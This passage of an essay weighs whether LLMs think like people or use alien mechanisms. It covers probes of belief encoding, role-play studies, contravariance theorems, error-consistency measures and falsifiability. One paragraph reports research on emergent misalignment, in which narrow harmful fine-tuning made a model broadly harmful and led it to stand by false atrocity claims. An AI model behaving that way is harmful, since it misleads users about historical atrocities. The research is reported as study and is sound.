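The researchers then copied the router's activity from a sentence about a different object in a different colour into the sentence about Anna's cup. In every case, the answer switched between the colour Anna believed the cup to be and its true colour, and never became the colour from the other sentence. The copied activity therefore carried the choice between belief and reality, but no particular colour. When they removed the belief router from OLMo-2, its accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to zero. When a question about the cup mentioned neither Anna nor the facts, the models mostly gave the true colour. The same arrangement appeared in three model families.

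These results support Yudkowsky and Soares on one point, since the models can report Anna's mistake without losing track of the truth. But they are not evidence for the difference view, because people can do this too. The experiment was also narrow, using short template sentences, mostly about colours. It stated the truth in the text, so the models never had to compare a speaker's error with something they had learned in training.

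Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested that harder case in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 play ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras. A probe scored statements on a scale where 0 is the model's average for falsehoods and 1 is its average for truths. Some statements were errors the character would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. The results showed much the same pattern as would be expected from an actress who knows she is acting. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, the model gave the character's identity 98% of the time, but its scores for these errors rose by only 0.05. When asked whether it was sure, it stood by the errors 14% of the time, compared with 65% for beliefs of the period that are still accepted.

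Deeper training gave a different result. Training the model on a written description of the character's outlook, and then on its own reflections in character, raised the scores of old errors by about 0.12. The model stood by these errors 62% of the time and denied modern facts much more often than before. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model harmful more generally. The scores of false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model stood by false claims 56% of the time. So Yudkowsky and Soares's picture fits prompting and light fine-tuning better than deeper training.

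The comparison also supports the premise that the learning process affects the mechanism. The two heavier methods made the model about equally resistant to correction but changed its encoding of truth by different amounts. This evidence is only suggestive, because the false claims differed between the two cases. The probes may also respond to how plausible a sentence is rather than to whether the model treats it as true.

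In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that playing a role can change how a model encodes truth, even without further training. They gave Google's Gemma 3 a scripted conversation in which it discusses chakras (spiritual energy centres) and ends up describing itself as a god. At the start, a probe could separate true answers from false ones. By the end, the probe still worked for general science questions, but its results had reversed for questions about chakras. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero. In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the encoding flipped back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. A science fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

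Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in what the model believes. If they are right, their probe was tracking what counts as correct for the current role, and the model must encode any separate knowledge of the truth elsewhere, though they did not find out where. Sturgeon and colleagues saw little change from prompting alone, but the two groups used different models, roles and probes, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

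There is less evidence about anger. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a calm actress also needs a concept of anger to predict how angry people will behave, so we can't tell from this finding whether the model is more like her or the people she portrays.

### Aliens, brain scans and program logs

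In a 2023 post, Max H uses thought experiments to argue that a system can predict a process well without resembling it. The post covers only predicting the next token or the next few, and excludes models that write out their reasoning. Its conclusions therefore may not apply to the leading models of 2026, which often reason at length before they reply.

Max H imagines aliens training a Transformer on their own civilisation's internet, and asks whether this model would think like the aliens or like our LLMs. The model would have the same architecture as our LLMs but learn from the aliens' data, so the question separates these two parts of the learning process. Max H allows that aliens, people and both kinds of model may all be similar in some important sense. Max H then imagines a model trained on both human and alien text that can translate between them without having seen any translations,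 and compares it with the linguist Daniel Everett, who demonstrates how he starts to learn a language by interacting with a speaker with whom he shares no language. Even if the model came to translate as well as Everett, it would have learned very differently.

In another thought experiment, developers train a model on brain scans instead of text. They cut a long series of scans into "thought tokens" and train the model to predict the next one. Max H suggests that this model might mimic the output of human thinking better than current LLMs do, and might share some features of the brain's architecture. There is good reason to expect this, because fewer mechanisms can predict data that includes more intermediate states. For example, a model that has to predict only a pupil's answer to 17 × 24 could look up 408 in a table, but one that has to predict the pupil's written working must also produce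 68 and 340 at the right points. Ordinary text already includes some intermediate states, because people sometimes write down how they solved a problem.

Max H also imagines a model trained only on the logs that computer programs produce. A person might predict the next line by guessing what the program does and then running it mentally. Max H thinks the model would probably do something closer to memorising the structure of many logs and interpolating between them, but accepts that its early layers might reconstruct the program and its later layers run a few steps of it. Even then, the model might not work as the computer does. People who trace a Python program in their heads follow its statements without translating them into processor instructions, so they share the computer's steps only at the level of the Python code.

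These cases show which comparisons would be informative, but none is evidence by itself, because Max H can only say what seems likely. The logs case is the easiest to turn into an experiment, because researchers can write the program themselves and then check whether the model has reconstructed it.

### A model trained on Klingon

The alien model came up again in 2026, in the comments on *The persona selection model*. The post argues that an AI assistant's behaviour comes largely from a character that the LLM learned to simulate, and describes assistants as "astonishingly human-like". One commenter thought this was an overstatement and offered to bet that an LLM trained on alien text would have more in common with our LLMs, in both behaviour and internals, than our LLMs have with people or the alien LLM has with aliens.

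Another commenter asked which behaviours the bet covered, and suggested the repetitive loops that models with only pretraining sometimes get stuck in. This commenter thought that data mattered more than architecture for most behaviour, and cited the result about random labels as evidence. On this view, a Transformer trained on English learns a different algorithm from one trained on Klingon, an alien language in *Star Trek*, rather than both using one fixed algorithm that can handle either language.

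The commenter who offered the bet replied that LLMs write a whole file of code in one go without getting tired or bored, and start each session with no memory of the last except what is in their notes. No human programmer works like this, but an LLM trained on Klingon presumably would. Chemistry and mathematics would be much the same in the human and Klingon texts. The other commenter agreed about the one-shot writing and the lack of memory, but pointed out that the human text is full of "humans doing human things". To predict English text well, a model has to predict how people judge moral dilemmas, and the Klingon model would have no information about that. If developers connect these predictions to actions, for instance by letting the model issue commands to a computer, then what the system does depends on the model's predictions of human moral judgement.

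The two commenters agree on most of the facts but focus on different similarities. Memory and one-shot writing come mainly from the architecture and the way the model runs, while moral judgements come from the data, so a model could resemble other LLMs in its memory and writing but people in its moral judgements. The example of moral dilemmas also does not show shared cognition, because a Klingon anthropologist who studied humans for long enough could predict our judgements without reaching moral conclusions the way we do. It does show that the predictor must encode a great deal about people. The four-step argument leaves this out because it treats human text as just another difference between the two learning processes.

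### One capacity in the service of another objective

Long takes a position between the two views. His essay describes an argument between someone who dismisses LLMs as just predicting the next token and making things up, and someone who replies that humans do the same. He thinks both are mistaken. Even a model trained only to predict could learn other abilities that help it do so. Steele and colleagues' experiment illustrates this, since some of the models they studied had only been through pretraining. Nobody had trained them specifically to keep a character's beliefs apart from the facts, but doing so helps to predict text.

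"Just next-token prediction" is also a poor explanation of what a particular model does, because it applies equally to every model. GPT-2 wrote fluent but chaotic English and GPT-5 is a competent programmer, so the objective they share can't explain the difference between them. This undermines any direct inference from the prediction objective to non-human cognition. It doesn't support an inference to human-like cognition either, and Long thinks LLMs are quite different from people.

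Long looks for evidence of the differences in patterns of error. One example is the Reversal Curse, in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction fails to retrieve it in the other. It may correctly name a man's mother but fail to name her son when asked about her. Long thinks this suggests that LLMs store knowledge by a rather different mechanism than people do. The Reversal Curse is much better evidence than the fact that LLMs make things up, because people do that too, though Long expects the patterns and causes to differ.

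Max H argues that similar mistakes are weak evidence of similar cognition, because there are many ways to get something wrong and two systems of roughly equal ability will tend to fail on the same hard problems. This is compatible with Long's position if we separate how often a system errs from how it errs. If a pupil and a model both answer 102 to 17 × 24, it becomes more likely that both forgot to shift a row, whereas a shared failure alone is little evidence that they work the same way. The Reversal Curse also needs care, because people find some things harder in reverse too, such as reciting the alphabet, and models can usually reverse a fact that they have just read in the prompt. The curse therefore suggests a difference in how training stores facts in the weights, which may not extend to how a model reasons about information in the prompt.

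## The argument that different learning processes can reach the same cognition

The conclusion of the difference view's four-step argument is only that LLMs and people *probably* use different mechanisms, so a single pair of unlike learners with the same mechanism would not refute it. Defenders of the convergence view make a modest claim and a strong one. The modest claim is that unlike learning processes can produce the same cognition, and one real case would prove it. That case would not be enough to prove the strong claim, which is that they usually do.

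In many disputes, people confuse the two claims. A defender points to one match and concludes that matches are typical, or a critic points to a mismatch and concludes that such different learners could never match. Predicting what an LLM is like inside from its good performance requires the strong claim.

The modest claim is fairly secure for simple representations. Many neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to an edge or stripe at one angle in one small part of the visual field. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) point out in *Contravariance Theory* that networks that learn to classify photographs develop similar detectors in their early layers. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained similar detectors from a program that had no labels and only had to encode patches of natural images with few active units. The brain and the two programs developed these detectors despite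 differing in their data, objectives and update rules, but detecting edges is much simpler than grammar or reasoning.

### Camera eyes

Biologists call it convergent evolution when separate lineages evolve similar solutions. The standard example is the camera eye. Vertebrates and octopuses both have one, but their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had little more than a patch of light-sensitive cells.

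| | Human eye | Octopus eye |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Dark chamber with an iris, a lens and a retina | The same |
| Focusing | Muscles change the lens's shape | Muscles move the lens |
| Wiring of the retina | Nerve fibres run in front of the light receptors and leave through a blind spot | Nerve fibres leave from behind, so there is no blind spot |
| Receptor's response to light | Voltage falls | Voltage rises |

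The two eyes share an optical design but differ in their wiring and in the chemistry of their receptors. If an LLM and a person were alike to this degree, there would be evidence for both the convergence view and the difference view. Cao and Yamins accept a fairly coarse match. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) explains that, under their standard, a model's internal structure need not be identical to the brain's if the two correspond at a suitable level of abstraction.

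The camera eye is also a hand-picked example. Insects see with compound eyes made of many small lenses, and scallops form images with mirrors. Textbooks feature the camera eye because the resemblance is striking, so we can't use it to estimate how often different processes reach the same result. The two lineages also weren't fully independent, since both use versions of the same gene, Pax6, to start building an eye.

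### Hard tasks and few solutions

A compound eye as sharp as a human's would have to be roughly a metre across, so a large animal that needs sharp vision has few options besides the camera eye. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins generalise this in their contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has. They call task A harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. For example, far fewer networks can sort photographs of real objects into 1,000 categories than can tell two geometric shapes apart on a grey background.

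Cao and Yamins accept that the principle is a tautology because, by their definition, making a task harder can only rule out solutions. For example, if the task changes from multiplying two-digit numbers to multiplying any whole numbers, a printed table no longer works, but column multiplication, halving and doubling, and any other general method still do. To get from fewer solutions to the same solution, we also need to assume that the remaining solutions resemble each other.

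A harder task can make a match less likely. Suppose two learners have to multiply two-digit numbers, and each independently settles on a printed table with probability 0.9. Otherwise, one uses columns and the other uses halving and doubling. Both choose the table, and so match, 81% of the time. If the task expands to all whole numbers, no printed table can cover it, so each learner uses its other method and they never match.

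Yamins and Aran Nayebi have tried to supply the missing premise with theorems about artificial networks. Two layers are weakly aligned if fixed weighted sums, plus constants, convert the activity of one into that of the other. They are strongly aligned if their units match one to one, differing at most in scale. The first theorem is that if networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, the units that the task uses at the earlier layer must be strongly aligned.

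This works because of the nonlinear function between layers, which in many networks replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose network A has two units with values $x$ and $y$, and network B has two with values $x+y$ and $x-y$. The networks are weakly aligned, because adding and subtracting converts one pair into the other. The table gives the values after the nonlinear function.

| $x, y$ | A's two units | B's first unit |
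|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |

A weighted sum of A's units that gives 0 in the first three rows must have zero weights and a zero constant, so it also gives 0 in the last row, where B has 2. The networks are therefore no longer weakly aligned. They can stay weakly aligned on both sides of the nonlinear function only if their individual units correspond.

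According to the second theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at their final layer and contain no redundant units, they are also strongly aligned at earlier layers, with extremely rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks.

That conclusion depends on conditions that nobody has shown to hold for LLMs and people. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks and brains are minimal, and whether training might lead networks to the rare exceptions. The theorems also compare networks built from the same kinds of layer, and assume that the final layers already agree. If they agree only approximately, the guarantee can weaken with every layer. The bound uses the square of the mismatch, so if the mismatch can double at each step back, the square can grow about a millionfold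 over ten layers. Most importantly, contravariance concerns two solutions to the same task. Predicting the next token is hard, but it isn't the task that evolution and childhood shaped the brain to perform.

Experiments on small recurrent networks give mixed results. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which harder tasks made the networks' activity more similar across training runs, even as their weights became more different. But *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports substantial variety in the solutions for three tasks and much less for a fourth. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task with the same error measure developed several different internal structures.

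How similarly networks solve a task can depend on the size of their output weights as well as on the task. According to *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023), networks with small output weights solved a task in nearly the same way each time, while networks with large ones solved it in visibly different ways. With small weights, the network's main activity has to produce the output, so the task constrains that activity closely. With large weights, a little activity is enough to produce the output, and the rest can vary more freely.

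A defender of contravariance can reply that these tasks were too easy. That reply is fair only if difficulty can be measured without looking at whether the solutions converged. Yamins and Nayebi propose such a measure, the smallest number of nonlinear units that a layer needs to solve the task. They guess that real networks need a sizeable share of their units, but acknowledge that this has to be tested with experiments, such as removing units or retraining narrower networks.

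### A shared taste for simplicity

Even if several mechanisms could perform a hard task, two learners will still arrive at the same one if both favour the simplest. The AI researcher Sergey Levine describes a version of this reasoning in *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025). Physicists accept Hooke's law of springs partly because it is simple and predicts well. Similarly, if a simple algorithm reproduces much of what the mind does, we might suppose that it resembles the mind's own algorithm.

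But which method is simplest depends on the operations a learner already has, so two learners that both favour simplicity may end up with different algorithms. A computer that works in binary halves a number by dropping its last digit and doubles it by adding a zero at the end, so multiplying by halving and doubling suits it well. A pupil who knows the times tables will find column multiplication easier.

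*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) explains that separate networks often settle on effectively the same minimal solution. On simple memory tasks, they hold an item in steady activity, whereas brain recordings show that the activity behind a memory can keep changing while the memory lasts. The paper also cites a large set of networks that covered only a small part of the range of solutions compatible with brain data. These were the kind of easy tasks that Cao and Yamins warn against, so the results don't rule out convergence on hard ones. But they show that artificial networks can converge with each other without matching brains, so convergence among LLMs would not by itself establish convergence with people.

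### The same world behind the data

People and LLMs also learn about the same world, people through the senses and LLMs through text. Both sources reflect the same facts, such as that dogs have four legs and that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Perhaps any good learner ends up encoding this common structure, an idea that Huh and colleagues call the Platonic representation hypothesis. Yamins and Nayebi expect a shared task to produce more similarity than a shared world does.

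Language models and people have very different access to the world. The Decoder reports that researchers at Meta and New York University describe text as a lossy compression of reality. Writers leave out much of what every reader already knows from having a body. Even direct access to the same surroundings doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. The linguist Philip Resnik gives the example of sharks and dolphins, which both catch prey in the sea, though sharks sense electric fields and dolphins listen for echoes.

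### "Not alien at all"

Jacob Cannell has made one of the boldest versions of the strong claim in comments on LessWrong, where he describes LLMs as "extremely human, not alien at all". He thinks they learn much as the cortex does, come to share its internal representations, and acquire human biases and limitations. He is comparing them to the brain's language areas, not the whole brain. He considers the difference in hardware mostly irrelevant.

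Cannell argues that different learning processes can reach the same cognition because physics allows only a narrow set of efficient solutions. He adds that LLMs learn from the output of human brains, so training distils those brains into the network. His evidence comes largely from comparisons between models and brain recordings. Another commenter objected that such comparisons may show similar statistics without similar concepts.

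The same commenter objected that Cannell's argument would also apply to an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power that tests every possible program against the data. This predictor would have the same data as people and a similar objective, but it wouldn't work as they do. Cannell answered that it would recreate whole worlds, including human minds. The commenter replied that people obviously don't represent things this way, since nobody predicts a friend by running an exact simulation of the friend's brain. The commenter seems right that a system can contain a human mind without working like one, but no real LLM has the ideal predictor's resources, and Cannell expects convergence partly because resources are limited.

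Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, defend a more cautious position. Replying to critics of their earlier case for using language models in linguistics, they consider the objection that what models learn is "irreducibly alien". They think such dismissals often rest on a bad inference, that models can represent only strings of words because they train on strings of words. By the same reasoning, people, who learn to talk from sound, could represent only sounds. Tests that read and alter models' internal activity suggest that models do represent the hierarchical structure of sentences.

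Resnik, one of the critics, imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything people have ever written, and asks why anyone would expect the mechanisms in their heads to correspond to ours. He doubts that contravariance applies to language, because much of what makes language hard is that it breaks down into distinct subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald reply that psycholinguists have overemphasised this division, and that people seem to process sound, grammar and meaning together. They also argue that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from sharks whose brains they could probe, even if the mechanisms turned out to differ.

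The shark reply answers the charge that LLMs are too alien to be worth studying, but someone can fully accept that reply and still hold the difference view. Futrell and Mahowald concede that convergence may be possible and still not happen. One result they cite shows how much the learning process can matter. Recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order, but models trained on the same data with a more realistic objective learned a rule based on sentence structure, as linguists think people do.

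### Copying human minds

Levine offers a third explanation for why LLMs resemble people. They may have copied the mind's solutions from text that people wrote, rather than finding them independently. He calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". Cannell's second reason is the same. *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also combines independent discovery with copying. It argues that the regularity of the universe pushes networks towards brain-like solutions, and that human text helps them recover the language networks that generated it.

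If two pupils in separate rooms both multiply 17 by 24 in columns, that is some evidence that columns are a natural solution. If one copied the other's working, the match is evidence only of copying. Suppose a learner copies the other's mechanism with probability $c$, and otherwise settles on one of ten mechanisms independently, with the probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$ from the previous section. Then

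$P(\text{same}) = c + (1-c)\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i q_i$

The chance of a match is 81% when there is a strong shared preference for one mechanism and no copying, and 91% when there are no preferences but copying happens nine times out of ten. A match between an LLM and a person is therefore weak evidence that the task, simplicity or the world led both to the same mechanism. The octopus eye is good evidence of convergence because the octopus never had a vertebrate eye to copy.

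If a model copied people's internal steps as well as their words, that would still prove the modest claim, because gradient descent on text would have produced the same processing as a human childhood. But the copying might not extend that far, because text leaves out most of the steps behind it. A model could copy what people wrote but produce it by other means, like the actress who plays drunks.

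One way to tell copying from convergence is to remove the human source and see whether the resemblance still appears. It does for edge detectors, because Olshausen and Field's program learned from images of nature and developed something like V1. Levine says the resemblance has not appeared in models that predict video, which have not achieved what LLMs have. He thinks this is because LLMs could copy some of the representations people already had instead of learning about the world themselves. The difficulty of learning from video may also explain the gap. In a conversation with James Manyika, Yann LeCun says that learning from video is much harder than learning from text (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A text model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but doing this for every possible next video frame isn't feasible. Until someone separates these two causes, the gap between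 video and text models is weak evidence for copying.

Useless quirks can also help distinguish copying from convergence. Teachers suspect copying when two pupils make the same odd mistake, because the problem itself doesn't lead to it. The blind spot in vertebrate eyes is a quirk of this kind, and the octopus eye would probably have one if it had been copied from a vertebrate's, but it doesn't. So the human biases Cannell cites in LLMs may be better evidence for copying than for convergence. The exception would be a bias that helps any learner with limited time or memory, since two learners could well develop it independently.

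Researchers could also vary the methods that models copy. They might train one model on multiplications worked in columns and another on the same problems worked by halving and doubling, then reward both only for correct answers and examine how each one multiplies. If copying matters more, each model should keep the method from its text. If the task or a shared preference for simplicity matters more, both should drift towards one method. The reward stage is important because imitation alone would not push a model away from its source's method. For the same reason, copying suggests a ceiling near human ability.

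## What a prediction must do to separate the two views

Someone who holds the difference view can explain almost any result. They can call an LLM's cognition alien when it makes a mistake no person would make, and say it has imitated people without thinking as they do when it makes a mistake that people also make. Someone who holds the convergence view can likewise count every match as convergence and blame every mismatch on a task that was too easy. Evidence can separate the two views only if each side names in advance a result it does not expect.

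### What a claim has to forbid

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that scientific theories differ from others in being falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show them to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his example of two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who dives in to save it. A Freudian can explain the murder by a repressed desire and the rescue by a redirected form of the same desire, so neither act could count against Freud's theory. Einstein's general relativity, in contrast, implied that the sun would shift the apparent positions of stars by a definite amount, and Arthur Eddington could have found a different amount when he measured the shift during an eclipse in 1919.

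LLMs learn differently from people, but this would still be true if every step of their processing matched ours, so it doesn't rule out any finding about cognition. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a related mistake, the Redescription Fallacy, which is to argue that LLMs could not possibly be good models of a human capacity because they merely do linear algebra or predict the next token. The convergence claim that hard tasks have few solutions can't be refuted either until someone specifies which task and which solutions.

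To rule anything out, a claim must specify a difference in learning, the level of cognition it affects, and an observable result. Suppose someone claims that LLMs do not multiply in columns because they learn from text in which people rarely show their working. The difference in learning is how rarely the text shows working, and the level it affects is the algorithm. A pupil who works out 17 × 4 in columns multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28 and carries the 2. If the pupil misremembered the carry as 3, 17 × 4 would come out as 78 instead of 68, and 17 × 24 as 418 instead of 408. Another method, halving and doubling, never produces a carry of 2 in this problem. The claim therefore rules out a value inside the LLM that works like this carry, so that raising it by 1 turns 408 into 418 and causes the corresponding errors in other problems. Failing to find such a value would support the claim only a little,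 because researchers might have looked in the wrong place.

Popper thought untestable ideas could still have value. At first, Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the sun made no prediction that could have refuted it, but astronomers later worked out how to test it. The general difference view may be at a similar early stage.

### Escaping a bad result

Even a precise claim can survive a failed prediction, because researchers cannot test it in isolation. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains. A hypothesis yields a prediction only together with many other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is wrong. The multiplication test assumes that researchers can recognise the carry, that they can change it without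 disturbing anything else, and that people who learned the column method at school use it.

When a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to blame an assumption rather than the theory. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They also proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit, but it was never found, and the orbit had no satisfactory explanation until general relativity. Popper accepted saving a theory this way if the change produced new predictions that could fail. He objected to Marxists who blamed counter-revolutionaries for the survival of capitalism without saying what else we should then expect to see.

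The same standard applies to excuses in the debate about LLMs. Defenders of the difference view can legitimately say that a model copied an error from human text, because this implies that a model trained on other data will not make the error. Defenders of the convergence view can legitimately say that a task was too easy only if they have an independent measure of difficulty, such as the one Yamins and Nayebi propose.

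The objection "You used the wrong similarity measure" is easier to abuse. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes a literature "hopelessly replete with competing methods" for comparing brains and models. Some methods measure whether two systems arrange their responses to the same inputs in the same shape, others measure how well one system's activity predicts the other's, and some combine the two. As with the level of detail for comparing algorithms, researchers have to choose the measure before they see the results.

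### The exchange about errors

In *LLM cognition is probably not human like*, Max H argues that human-looking errors are weak evidence of human-like cognition. The example was inspired by a commenter called faul_sname, who had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from it. An LLM has to predict the output of a Python program that sets a to 3 and b to 5, swaps them, and prints a divided by b. The correct answer is 5/3, or about 1.67. When faul_sname tried this on an early OpenAI model, it predicted 1.0, which faul_sname considered an understandable mistake. Another commenter thought a person would be more likely to say 0.6, the result of forgetting the swap. So people can disagree about whether the same error is human-like.

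In a comment on Max H's post, faul_sname offered two explanations for why LLMs make mistakes like those of people who aren't paying attention. LLMs might have picked up the mistakes from human writing, in which case a model trained on sensor readings would not make them. Or an LLM and a person making a snap judgement might be doing the same sort of thing, which is closer to what faul_sname believed.

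To test this, faul_sname suggested finding a process that generates a complex but partly predictable sequence, then playing it to a person as sound and giving it to an untrained transformer as tokens. faul_sname expected that, after learning from the beginning of the sequence, both would be surprised by similar parts of the rest. The prediction covered only snap judgements. For GPT-4's chess, the right comparison was a blindfolded and slightly drunk grandmaster playing at speed, not a beginner trying hard. For the Python example, it was many experienced programmers guessing quickly, because asking one person to write down probabilities would make them stop and build an explicit model.

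Max H replied by imagining that GPT-3 makes snap-judgement mistakes on some problem and GPT-4 always gets it right. Max H thought it more likely that each model has some non-human kind of cognition, and GPT-4's performs better, than that the two have fundamentally different kinds. Max H also doubted that any experiment that only compared output errors, without investigating the mechanisms behind them, would be convincing, but agreed that such experiments "could definitely tell us something". faul_sname replied that a model that was always right about Python would have to be doing something different, since nothing gets near 100% without having a Python interpreter or being one. Unlike Max H, faul_sname also named a result that would refute the snap-judgement idea, namely a model debugging a complex new system by working out how it functions.

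Max H is right that matching errors cannot establish a shared algorithm, any more than matching answers can. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) cites Guest and Martin's argument that if a neural network works as the mind does, we should expect it to behave like a person, but a network can behave like a person and still work differently.

But error comparisons can also provide evidence against a shared strategy, a use that Max H's reply neglects. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) treats consistent errors as necessary for a shared strategy. If a person and an equally skilled transformer repeatedly mispredicted different parts of the sequence, that would count against faul_sname's idea, even if nobody had looked inside the transformer. Max H's position, as stated in the exchange, is compatible with any pattern of errors. That is reasonable for a claim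 about internal processing, but such a claim then needs a prediction about what researchers will find inside. Max H names a method, mechanistic interpretability (working out what a network's internal parts do), but doesn't predict what it will find.

The best feature of faul_sname's test is that the transformer never sees human text. Its main weakness is that every sequence has parts that are harder to predict, and these will surprise any competent learner. The test also has practical problems, because the listener has already heard a lifetime of speech and music, and a transformer that starts from random weights might need a longer sequence than anyone would listen to.

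Researchers could reduce the main weakness by testing learners on sequences that the training data allow them to continue in more than one way. Suppose each training sequence has three tones that read the same in both directions, such as high-low-high, followed by the same three tones again. A learner could conclude that the second half copies the first or reverses it. The researchers then play high-high-low. Copying gives high-high-low, while reversing gives low-high-high, and the training data favour neither. If learners chose at random, a person and a transformer would agree on one such choice half the time, but they would agree on all ten of ten independent choices only about once in a thousand times. Consistent agreement would be good evidence that they share an inductive bias, though not that they follow identical steps.

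### A request for a prediction about brain scans

Thane Ruthenis received a similar challenge in 2023. Ruthenis's *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would belong to the same class of systems as people, but that LLMs do not, so studying LLMs reveals little about AGI. When a commenter asked what evidence would change this view, Ruthenis described an AI that solves new mathematical problems by itself while writing software. The commenter objected that very few people could do that. If people are the proof that general intelligence is possible, Ruthenis's theory should also predict something about ordinary human thinking.

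The commenter then suggested scanning people's brains while they did the tasks Ruthenis had described, and measuring how similar the scans were. If people use one general algorithm for all these tasks, Ruthenis should expect more similarity than Jacob Cannell would. Ruthenis answered that something like this might work, but was unsure how to make it precise. Ruthenis was willing to debate predictions with Cannell and others, but did not expect the debate to be productive.

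The request has the right form because the two sides would predict different values for the same quantity. But it doesn't specify a similarity measure or a threshold for how similar the scans must be. Any two tasks that involve reading instructions and concentrating will produce somewhat similar scans. A scan also averages over many neurons, so two different algorithms that use the same region could look alike. And the result would only be about whether people have a general algorithm. To learn whether LLMs lack one, researchers would have to make a corresponding comparison inside a model.

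### How far a result should move belief

Duhem's argument implies that no single experiment can settle the question, but some results should still change our minds more than others. Let $S$ be the claim that an LLM and people share an algorithm for a particular task, $D$ the claim that they use different ones, and $E$ the result of an experiment. Bayes' theorem gives

$\dfrac{P(S \mid E)}{P(D \mid E)} = \dfrac{P(S)}{P(D)} \times \dfrac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid D)}$

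The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under each claim. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration, and the example starts from even odds.

| Experiment | Chance of a match if the algorithm is shared | Chance of a match if it is not | Belief in a shared algorithm after a match | Belief after no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare errors | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% | 33% |
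| Intervene on internals | 0.7 | 0.1 | 88% | 25% |

Finding shared errors raises belief in a shared algorithm only from 50% to 57%, because such errors are fairly likely even if the algorithms differ. Even if the algorithm is shared, the intervention is less likely to succeed than shared errors are to appear, since researchers may fail to find the right value. But a success is much more informative, because a different algorithm would rarely produce it. In this example, failing to find shared errors changes belief more than finding them does, which fits their role as a necessary condition.

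Ten independent findings of shared errors would raise belief to about 95%. But if all ten have the same cause, such as human text in the training data, they provide little more evidence than one. Improving the experiment would be better. If controls lowered the chance of shared errors between different algorithms from 0.6 to 0.2, and left the chance for the same algorithm at 0.8, a single match would raise belief to 80%.

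### Other causes of shared errors

One thing to control for is skill. If two systems answer with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors are independent, the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong is

$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$

Two systems that are each right 95% of the time will therefore agree in this sense on 90.5% of questions by chance. Geirhos and colleagues correct for this with a score called error consistency, $\kappa = (c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}})/(1 - c_{\text{exp}})$, where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Error consistency measures something other than skill. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 vision models with people on recognising silhouettes, and accuracy and error consistency ranked 37% of pairs of models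 in opposite orders.

The correction does not account for some questions being harder for everyone. To put Max H's objection in numbers, suppose a test has 90 easy questions that both systems always get right and ten hard ones that each gets right half the time, independently of the other. Both score 95% on average, and they agree on an average of 95 questions. Their error consistency is then about 0.47, even though only the difficulty of the questions links their errors.

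Comparing the systems' wrong answers helps separate the two views. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses misclassification agreement, which measures how often two systems choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, again corrected for chance. Some wrong answers are likely from any system, however, so researchers also need a comparison with an unrelated learner of equal skill.

Human text is harder to control for, because a model can copy human errors from it. It also complicates brain comparisons. *Towards a neural architecture of language* (2022) points out that GPT models learn from meanings that human brains produced, so a model may fit brain activity just because it holds a compressed record of meanings that the brain also encodes. Training a model on data that people did not produce rules out this explanation, but that model may be very unlike the LLMs in the debate.

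Models may also have seen the test itself. Many classic psychology experiments are online, along with the mistakes people usually make, so a model could reproduce a well-known error because it has read about it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests moving beyond familiar patterns, such as subject-verb agreement, and using models to make predictions about unexplored ones. If researchers record a model's answers before they test any people, the model cannot have learned the human results.

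### Candidate tests

Both views are about what usually happens, so one surprising result would not refute either. The table lists what each view would most naturally predict across many tasks.

| Test | Convergence view predicts | Difference view predicts | Evidence against convergence | Evidence against difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
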